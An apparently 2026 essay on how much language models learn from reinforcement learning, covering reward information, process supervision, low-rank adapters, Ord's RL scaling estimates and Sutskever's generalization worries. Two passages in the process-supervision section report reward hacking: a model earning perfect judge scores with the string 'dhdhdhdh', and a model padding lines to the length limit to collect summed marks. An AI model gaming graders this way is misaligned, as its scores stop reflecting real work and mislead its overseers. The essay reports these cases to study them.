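So the noise doesn't prevent learning, but it can greatly increase the number of attempts needed. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that a step raises the success rate from 10% to 12% takes nearly 4,000 attempts with the step and as many without it. Most steps in a long episode have a smaller effect, which takes even more attempts to detect.

Sutskever's remedy is the value function, which he explained to Patel with an example from chess. A player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach to a maths problem before concluding that it is unpromising. With a good value function, the training program could discourage the decision made a thousand steps earlier to take that approach, without waiting for a final answer. Sutskever saw this as a more productive use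 of computation, since long episodes use a lot of it and yield relatively little learning.

A value function can carry over what earlier episodes revealed, so the model learns more from each new one. But it adds no new information about which answers are right, because the training program fits it to the same final grades. That fits Sutskever's view that value functions only speed learning up.

### Grading every step

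The other remedy is to grade each step of the work, which researchers call process supervision. This provides more information, because each grade can carry up to one bit. Ord noted that scores for partial success could also raise the limit on learning from one reward, but he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

Partial solutions are hard to grade because half a proof, unlike a final answer, can't be checked with a simple comparison. Laboratories have tried using another language model as the judge, and Karpathy told Patel about a run where this went wrong. The reward suddenly shot up until the model appeared to have solved every problem perfectly, but its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training had included no such string, and it happened to give the string full marks.

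A developer can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. But the retrained judge will still have billions of weights and other weaknesses, which the model under training will also find. Karpathy thought a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He expected repeated repairs to make the weaknesses harder to find, though he wasn't sure, and he thought the field needed other ideas.

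In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with three kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

- With a single check of the final answer, accuracy rose to about 52% and stayed there.
- With a second model grading every line, accuracy reached 46 to 51% within 40 steps and fell to zero by about step 80.
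- With a larger model comparing every token with what it would have written itself, a method called distillation, accuracy rose steadily but only to about 43%.

The line-by-line grader failed because it didn't know the right answers and the training program added up its marks, so the model earned more credit for writing more lines. The model learned to keep writing until it hit the length limit, and stopped giving answers. This failure came from how Gernitis added up the rewards, so it doesn't show that step-by-step grading is flawed in general. The distillation result is harder to attribute to a flaw like this. Distillation supplied the most information of the three but produced the smallest lasting gain, because it rewarded resemblance to the larger model instead of correct answers.

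More recent designs try to avoid such traps. *DRACO* (2026) has a grader check an agent's steps against a list of criteria, then divides the episode's credit among the steps according to their quality. Because the total credit is fixed, padding should earn less reward than it did for Gernitis. Sutton would like agents to learn to predict what their actions will cause, but *DRACO* still doesn't train them to do so, because it gives no credit to text the agent didn't write, such as the output of its tools. *StraTA* (2026) comes closer to the review that Karpathy said was missing. After each attempt, the agent rereads what it did and flags the steps that neither contributed to success nor followed its plan, and the training program penalizes those steps.

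More detailed grades aren't always better. For agents that search for information, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) found that credit for finding evidence worked best when it went to the specific search that found it and the final answer was still rewarded. Stricter rules about which evidence counted did not reliably help.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Gernitis's first result suggests that a model can learn a substantial amount from few bits. The run had 100 steps of 16 attempts each, so the model received at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, from its rewards. Its accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points.

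The best explanation is that bits differ in usefulness. Pretraining supplies vast numbers of them, but most concern details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, to use Ord's example. A grade in RL records whether the model did the task, which is exactly what the developer wants to know. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in terms of signal and noise in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. When a model imitates a worked solution, nothing marks which features of the text matter, so the model has to absorb the writer's phrasing along with the method. In RL, the features that matter correlate with reward across many attempts, and the others average out. Pretraining may contain the same useful bits, but they are mixed with far more that are irrelevant to the task.

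Accepting this defence of RL means accepting much of the critics' argument. If RL works because the model needs only a few more bits of information to reach the desired behaviour, the model must already be close to that behaviour. Nobody could teach a model a language from scratch with pass-or-fail grades. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, while a model with a pass rate of 3% needs 99. Developers therefore often add a stage before RL called mid-training, in which the model learns by next-token prediction from text that resembles the RL tasks. They begin RL once the model succeeds often enough.

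The defence also implies that RL will sharpen the skills it rewards and do little for others. Ord reached the same conclusion when he had to explain how RL could succeed with so little information. His best guess was that the shortage limits how widely a model improves but not how good it gets at the tasks in its training.

### Reasoning with thirteen parameters

If RL delivers few bits, a model should need very little new storage to hold what it learns. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Where the original model has a table of weights $W$, the adapted one uses

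$$W'=W+\gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $A$ and $B$ are much smaller tables. The "rank" sets their size, and rank 1 is the smallest.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on two sets of maths problems. With RL, a rank-1 adapter of 3 million parameters did as well as training all 8 billion weights, as the company had expected from the information argument. In supervised learning, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded what they could hold. The RL training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the grades carried at most 320,000 bits, far less than the adapter could store. (For problems with a single right answer, the cap on groups of attempts lowers that to about 50,000.) A larger test on harder problems gave almost identical learning curves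 for small adapters, large adapters and full training, and the models learned to backtrack and check their work in every case.

Morris and colleagues shrank the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes in advance a few directions in which the weights can move and trains only how far to go in each, with many layers sharing the same numbers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems:

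| Parameters trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The adapter's thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run included about 90,000 graded attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, repeated three times), so the grades could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the adapter could hold. For this task, at least, the grades could supply enough information to set the parameters.

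Much of the jump from 76% on GSM8K may come from learning the expected format, since the same model scored 88% before training in another evaluation, which Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of problems, the model's average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL could change 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when it could change all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training all of them.

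Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to get the same benefit, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics. The experiment shows that a few bits can produce a large improvement, but it is also consistent with the suspicion that RL mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

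In Gernitis's project, rank-1 adapters matched full training for all three kinds of reward, including the one that graded every token. This casts some doubt on the reasoning that led to these experiments, because if small adapters suffice because pass-or-fail grades carry so little information, richer rewards should need larger adapters. But each run covered only 1,600 episodes, so even the richest reward may not have exceeded the capacity of the smallest adapter. It is safer to conclude that small adapters are enough for RL than that the shortage of information is the reason.

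### Small changes, measured directly

A small adapter shows that a small change is sufficient, but ordinary RL can alter every weight and might make a larger one. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. RL had moved the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size, while long stretches of pretraining had moved them by more than a third. The changes from RL affected the models' output 400 to 1,500 times as much as random changes of the same size, compared with about five times as much for changes from imitating examples and about the same for those from pretraining.

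That supports the idea of a short, precise move. But precision isn't unique to RL. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers rather than graded episodes, scored from about 400 to more than 22,000. The measure also counts any change in the output, not just improvements.

Small updates have one clear benefit. An update that fits in a few hundred bits has no room to memorize thousands of answers, so if it does well on the training problems it should do nearly as well on new ones of the same kind. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a guarantee. For an update of $C$ bits trained on $m$ problems, with many attempts at each, the success rate on new problems falls short of the measured one by at most about

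$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a $\delta$ of 5%, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points. For 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, the formula permits a shortfall of far more than 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their updates kept 84 to 97% of the performance of ordinary adapters and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was well above that of the untrained model in all four areas. They first trained a larger adapter with RL, then distilled it into a tiny one. In mathematics, this gave about 10% more reward than training the tiny adapter directly with RL. Although the final update was small, a laboratory would still have to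 pay for all the training used to find it.

Tan and colleagues came closest to measuring what the critics were arguing about. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once by imitation and once with GRPO, and both versions reached about 94% accuracy. The adapter trained by imitation stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the one trained with GRPO stored about 57. They then hid codes in another set of training data, so that the model could answer some questions only by memorizing the code. When trained by imitation, the model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit codes, but it stored none of either when trained with GRPO.

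The model never guessed any of the eight-digit codes, so it never earned a reward for one. It sometimes guessed a two-digit code. For codes that appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 guesses at each, and at most 10 were right, too few for it to learn the code. On the additions, which the model usually got right already, GRPO repeatedly rewarded full correct answers, and the model stored some of them. The one-bit limit therefore matters most for answers that a model rarely produces. It is a serious obstacle to teaching a model unfamiliar facts, but a much smaller one to making it choose well among things it can already do.

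### When the task takes a month

The objection gets stronger as tasks get longer. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who imagined training a model on work that takes weeks and called one bit a month "a slow way to make progress". A computer can run many such projects at once and faster than a person would, but it still has to generate all the text.

How much this matters depends on how many attempts a model needs. If Morris and colleagues' 90,000 attempts had each taken a million tokens, they would have used 90 billion tokens, a small fraction of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through about 5.3 million attempts. At a million tokens each, those would have used 5.3 trillion tokens, more than a third of Llama 3's total, and generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than processing existing text. Long projects also offer more places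 for an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a test passes, and each check can add information before the end. Researchers have to train models with different amounts of RL and measure the improvement to find out how many attempts a model needs, because they can't work that out by counting bits.

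## How fast ability grows with more reinforcement learning

OpenAI has published a few charts that show its models improving as it trained them with more RL. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) used them to estimate how much RL compute an improvement takes. He concluded that RL had improved models cheaply only because developers started with so little of it, and that they would soon be unable to afford the increases needed for further gains. His reading of the charts is fairly well supported, but his largest estimate, that one more jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, is much less so.

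### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

Ord started with two graphs from the announcement of o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME exam against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances mean equal multiples of compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from these axes, but Ord worked out that each covered a factor of about 100. His revised version of November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a labelled copy that confirms this.

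The points on each graph lie close to a straight line. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy went from about 20% to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more RL compute, it went from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore multiply RL compute by

$$10^{60/16.5}\approx 4{,}300.$$

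Ord treated the RL slope as exactly half the other slope, so the required increase in compute is four tenfold steps, or a factor of 10,000. A chart from the launch of o3 gives a similar figure. On another version of the AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as OpenAI increased RL compute by a factor of 10,000, first for o1 and then for o3. At that rate, 15.5 points per tenfold increase, the same 60 points would take a factor of about 7,400, so "about 10,000" is a fair rounding for this exam. Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other test.

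Ord also compared whole models. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. This fits the pattern, since threefold is about half of tenfold on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5 in turn matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two other tests, of software repair and graduate-level science. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord didn't know how much RL training GPT-5 had received and inferred another tenfold increase because that would fit the pattern.

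A reader of the essay made the more basic objection that more RL also raises the level at which extra thinking time stops helping, so the two kinds of compute aren't interchangeable. Few people would expect Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, to perform as well without its RL training if it simply had 100 times longer to think. Ord agreed that RL makes long reasoning useful, and said most of its benefit came from this. In an earlier comparison of two Claude models, he had found that RL let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, and that the extra length contributed much more than the improvement at a fixed length. But somebody then has to pay for the longer reasoning every time, he replied. This is reasonable, but it means his exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 applies only to problems that a model can already solve by thinking longer.

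### From an exam to a GPT generation

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. To convert such a step into RL compute, Ord used two earlier estimates, one from research on board games and one by Epoch AI. Both found that 100 times more training compute has about the same effect as 1,000 times more inference compute, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT step would take six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

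Small errors in the slopes change the result of this calculation a lot, because the ratio of the slopes is used as an exponent. With the slopes as read from the o1 graphs, the ratio is 1.8 instead of 2 and the result drops to about 280,000. If a better training method doubled the RL slope, the result would be 1,000. Ord called the result an educated guess, and it is best to treat it as one. It supports the view that RL was scaling worse than pretraining had, but it is too imprecise to show whether the next large improvement will take a thousand times more compute or a million times more.

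### When the increases stop being cheap

His cost argument depends much less on the exact slope. Developers could increase RL compute enormously at first because it was a tiny part of the total. If pretraining costs 1 unit and RL starts at 0.01, successive tenfold increases look like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
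| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Published figures suggest that the industry moved down this table quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also describes the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggests that its RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

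Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly all training compute by a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Ord estimated that using RL to achieve a gain the size of one GPT generation would require replacing each of those GPUs with five new data centres, each as large as the one that held all 200,000, and using five years of the world's electricity.

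In October, Ord expected ten times more RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. After that, he expected most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which he thought gave the model more time to solve a problem but did not make it more intelligent.

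The arithmetic in the table is hard to dispute, but it shows only that increases get expensive, and companies may still pay for them. Ord's broader conclusion, that longer reasoning is the only form of scaling left, also assumes that pretraining had stalled. The measurements of OpenAI's base models that Raschka analysed in 2026 are evidence against that assumption.

### Why the RL line is less steep

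Ord connected the poor slope to his earlier finding that RL provides far less information per unit of compute than pretraining. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose accuracy in pretraining grows with compute $C$ as $a+b\log_{10}C$, and RL needs $k$ times as much compute for the same information. Then accuracy under RL is

$$a+b\log_{10}(C/k)=(a-b\log_{10}k)+b\log_{10}C.$$

The penalty moves the line to the right but leaves its slope at $b$. Even if $k$ is 10,000, each tenfold increase in compute raises ability as much as it does in pretraining. The line would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

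Ord accepted this. He said he had meant a loose connection between two large inefficiencies, and that the theory didn't have quite the right shape to explain the data. The commenter had suggested longer episodes as one possible cause, and Ord worked it through. During R1-Zero's training, the average attempt grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the $n$th step costs an amount proportional to $n$, the total cost of $n$ steps grows as $n^2$. A hundred times more compute then pays for only ten times more steps, and

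$$a+b\log_{10}n=a'+\tfrac{b}{2}\log_{10}C,$$

where $a'$ is another constant. The slope halves. The commenter agreed and generalized the result: if length grows as $n^q$, the slope falls to $b/(q+1)$.

This explains only part of what Ord found, because his millionfold estimate requires three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, and longer episodes account for only twice as many. He warned that he had made some big assumptions and hadn't checked the argument on paper. The commenter guessed that RL needs between 1.5 and 2 times as many, which would put a GPT-sized jump at 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. He also expected the slope to improve as companies spent more on training tasks. Early on, compute had been much cheaper to increase than the supply of good problems, so models probably trained too long on too few problems.

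Later training runs fit the revised account. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a run that capped attempts at 8,000 tokens and then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. The short limit saved computation early on, when the model rarely needed long reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes another way to hold length down, which was to penalize long reasoning during RL. On tests such as the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its solutions again to improve further. Developers can at least partly control episode length, and also the slope if Ord's revised explanation is right.

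### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) responded to Ord. It agreed with much of his argument, including that spending on more inference often looks like better value than spending on more RL for problems a model can already solve by thinking longer. It disputed how much could be concluded from his numbers.

The first complaint was that the data were only a few points on charts without numbered axes, from a company that doesn't disclose the details that affect such curves. The labelled chart in Ord's November version resolves only the doubt about the axes. Epoch AI also thought that RL had probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of the budget, and much of the later effort went into new kinds of task instead of higher scores in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI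 cited experiments by Khatri and colleagues as evidence that the method matters, because their best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Those runs show that the slope can change, but they were much smaller than OpenAI's and don't establish what its slope was in 2026.

Epoch AI also argued that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that prices in general fall five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI added that benchmarks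 may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

That is a good answer to the idea of a permanent burden, but it concerns abilities that already exist, and new ones are still expensive at first. If a GPT-sized jump needs 1,000 times more inference, as Ord assumed, the price would take about three to four years to come back down at Epoch AI's rates, or six at Ord's own estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year. He doubted that many customers would pay in the meantime, since a typical subscriber spends less than a dollar a day. Another commenter replied that models able to do longer tasks would be worth far more to their users, which seems right for a company that wants software written.

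### Curves from controlled experiments

Outsiders reading a laboratory's chart can't tell what else changed along the way. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, ran the experiments themselves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept 1,000 problems aside, and measured the pass rate on those every 100 steps. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

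$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate after RL compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply it climbs.

On such a curve, how much a model gains from ten times more compute depends on where it already is. If $B=1$, a run that has used a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ has made 9% of its eventual gain. A tenfold increase in compute takes it to 50% and a second takes it to 91%, but a third adds only 8 points. The middle of the curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI's graphs did, and Ord presumed that he was looking at the middle of an S-curve.

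Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, then continued training to 100,000. The model's performance closely matched the curve's prediction. The same was true of a larger model when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000.

They also changed the training method one piece at a time. Some changes moved the ceiling. The software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities, and computing the last layer more precisely in both raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. (Repeated runs varied by about 0.02.) The choice of loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights, also affected the ceiling. Training on more problems at once and allowing longer answers both slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Changing how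 they scaled the advantages or kept the hardware busy while long attempts finished mainly affected speed.

The division between ceiling and speed is less clean than the paper's summary suggests. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, undoing any single choice barely changed the ceiling. By then, even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

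Model size had a bigger effect. The larger model, a version of Llama 4, passed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. In other work, too, RL achieved more when it started from a better model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games before giving them RL, and found that longer pretraining kept raising the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. According to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*, the coding company Cursor found that lower prediction error before RL led to better performance after it. The ceiling that Khatri and colleagues fitted applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data, so a laboratory can start a new curve at any point by switching to a better model or adding new kinds of problem.

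It is hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is within reach. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning. Ord's straight line and the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues are therefore compatible over the range measured so far, and early results alone can't settle which to trust beyond it.

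Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested game-playing agents rather than language models in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They found that an agent's score was hard to predict from its compute because rewards in a game don't track progress smoothly. Ratings based on a version of Elo, the chess rating system, were easier to predict. To calculate them, the researchers gave every pair of agents the same set of game levels, and the agent with the higher score won each level. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, that means the agent with ten times the compute wins about four levels in five. This trend predicted results with up to 100 times more compute. But in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that no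 scaling law will hold for every RL environment.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Several companies have since described much larger increases in RL, though usually without the figures needed to repeat Ord's calculation.

Meta showed that Muse Spark's success on its training problems grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, with smooth gains on problems it hadn't trained on. Microsoft AI reported a similar line over thousands of steps, by the end of which its model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME. Both companies measured progress against steps, but later steps use more compute when the model's attempts get longer, so a line that is straight in steps flattens when plotted against compute. Microsoft's line also combines several runs. Runs sometimes collapsed, and the company restarted them by training a fresh model on reasoning that the old one had produced. It used the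 same technique to switch to better base models partway through. These results are good evidence that a company can keep improving a model with RL for a long time, but they don't reliably show how much a model improves from more RL compute alone.

Two makers of coding models kept the base model fixed, which makes their results more informative:

| Company and model | Increase in RL | Reported result |
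| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, Composer 1.5 | 20 times | 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work |
| Cognition, early SWE-1.6 | Capacity for 100 times more compute, plus a better recipe | 11% higher score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering |

The Cursor figures come from a secondhand account, Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), which says that Composer 1.5 used more compute after pretraining than during it. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, adds that the model improved most on difficult tasks in the company's own tests. Cognition's result is from *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model still in training, so it may not have used all of the new capacity yet. A few points on one test can be harder to gain than many on another, so an 11% improvement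 for up to 100 times more compute may be less modest than it looks next to the 33 points that o1 gained on the AIME.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* makes the stronger claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that RL and other later training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If so, RL achieved a great deal. But these models also reasoned for longer, and Ord was trying to separate out that contribution. His argument also already allows for the years when RL used little compute.

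None of these disclosures gives a new value for Ord's ratio. His estimate for o1 and o3 on the AIME still looks roughly right. The ratio could well be better for the newest models, given what Khatri and colleagues achieved by changing the method. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to say by how much.

### Patel and the prestige of scaling laws

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel accused optimists of trying to "launder the prestige" of pretraining, which scaling laws had made highly predictable. He thought they were using pretraining's reputation to justify confidence in RL with verifiable rewards, which had no well-fitted public trend. He cited Ord's millionfold estimate.

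His claim that no such trend existed was wrong if taken literally, because Khatri and colleagues had published one in October and it passed its test. But they also wrote that scaling RL "remains more art than science", and their curve predicts only how a particular model will do on more problems like the ones in its training, which is much narrower than what optimists need. Pretraining laws describe prediction error on general text and hold across several tenfold increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts over a factor of two or three, as did Cheng and colleagues a year later, with mixed results outside mathematics. Zheng and colleagues succeeded in a test over a factor of a hundred, but only on two games.

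Patel's criticism of confident forecasts was therefore fair, and the research of 2026 has only partly answered it. It is a weaker argument that RL will disappoint, because without a scaling law the gains from more RL could be larger or smaller than expected. Ord's millionfold figure, which Patel used to suggest that the gains would be small, is supported by less evidence than the RL curves he criticized.

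## Why models may generalize worse than people

Scaling curves for RL measure how well a model does on more problems of the kind it trained on. Sutskever's complaint was about how models do on other kinds of problems. He told Patel that models were passing very hard tests while their economic effect lagged dramatically behind, and he suspected that poor generalization explained much of the difference.

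He used that word for two claims. The first is that models need far more data than people to reach the same skill, which researchers call poor sample efficiency. The second is that skill at one task carries over badly to others, which they call poor transfer. A learner can have one fault without the other. For example, a program that mastered chess from ten games would be extremely sample-efficient but could still know nothing except chess. Good evidence supports the first claim, although the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as data. The second claim is true for some kinds of training but not others.

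### Two students and a returning bug

Sutskever gave an example from programming. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating. He wasn't sure how a system that does so well in tests could do this, but he suggested two possible explanations. The one he called more whimsical was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused".

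Sutskever's other explanation concerned the choice of training material. Pretraining uses all available text, so nobody has to choose. RL needs environments that people design. Sutskever suspected that the designers take inspiration from benchmarks, mostly without meaning to, because they want a new model to score well at release. If skills also transfer poorly, a model trained this way will do much better on benchmarks than on real work. He offered no data for this, only what he had heard about how companies build environments.

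Sutskever then described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

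The analogy is a good reason to distrust benchmarks, because a contest result should count for less when the contestant has practised for little else. It does not show that heavy practice also makes a model narrower, which experiments would have to test. The second student did well on a hundredth of the practice and is therefore more talented, and talent predicts a better career whatever the first student did. Nothing in the story indicates that the first student's other 9,900 hours did any harm.

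Patel divided the problem a little differently. His second question was why teaching a model requires custom-built rewards and a planned curriculum when a junior researcher can pick up a way of thinking from conversation. He connected this question with learning on the job.

### Two hundred million words

Patel compared the sample efficiency of people and models in his June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He calculated that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he called close to a million times more.

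The estimate's figure for humans is sound, since 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day over 18 years comes to 210 million. The millionfold ratio is high. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 times the human figure. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, or 200,000 times the human figure. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens. But a factor of 75,000 would support Patel's point almost as well.

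A bigger problem is that the ratio compares how much data the two learners took in, not how much each needed to learn the same skill. A language model ends up with some knowledge of nearly every subject on the internet, and according to the post, even models from 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. By contrast, Sutskever said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but doesn't make certain mistakes that models do. "Whatever they do know, they know much more deeply somehow," he said.

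Patel wrote that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even if all 16 previous years count as training data, self-driving companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Tesla's mileage fits that estimate. Its customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software in control under supervision. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or some 3,600 times the waking hours in a 16-year-old's life. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would take only about 70 times those waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are only a rough measure of training data, because a company need not train on all of them.

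### How much data a bigger model would save

One possible explanation is that the brain is bigger, since larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one weight, the brain is 20 times the size of the five-trillion-weight models that Patel took as typical of the frontier.

Patel replied with a scaling law from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper of 2022. It gives the prediction error of a model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens, as

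$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little data. The exponents are $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

Training compute is proportional to $N\times D$. A developer with a fixed budget gets the lowest error when a small shift from data to weights no longer helps, which happens when

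$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At that point the size term is $\beta/\alpha$, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term vanishes, so the developer can cut the data to some smaller amount $D'$ until the data term alone equals the old total:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}=1.82^{3.57}\approx 8.5.$$

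An infinitely large model would therefore need about 8.5 times less data to reach the same error, a figure Patel rounded to ten. A model 20 times larger, the size he gives for the brain, would need only about 4.5 times less.

The calculation assumes that the starting model is compute-optimal, but many models aren't. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on more text than is compute-optimal. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size, increasing the size to infinity would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 29, still far short of 75,000.

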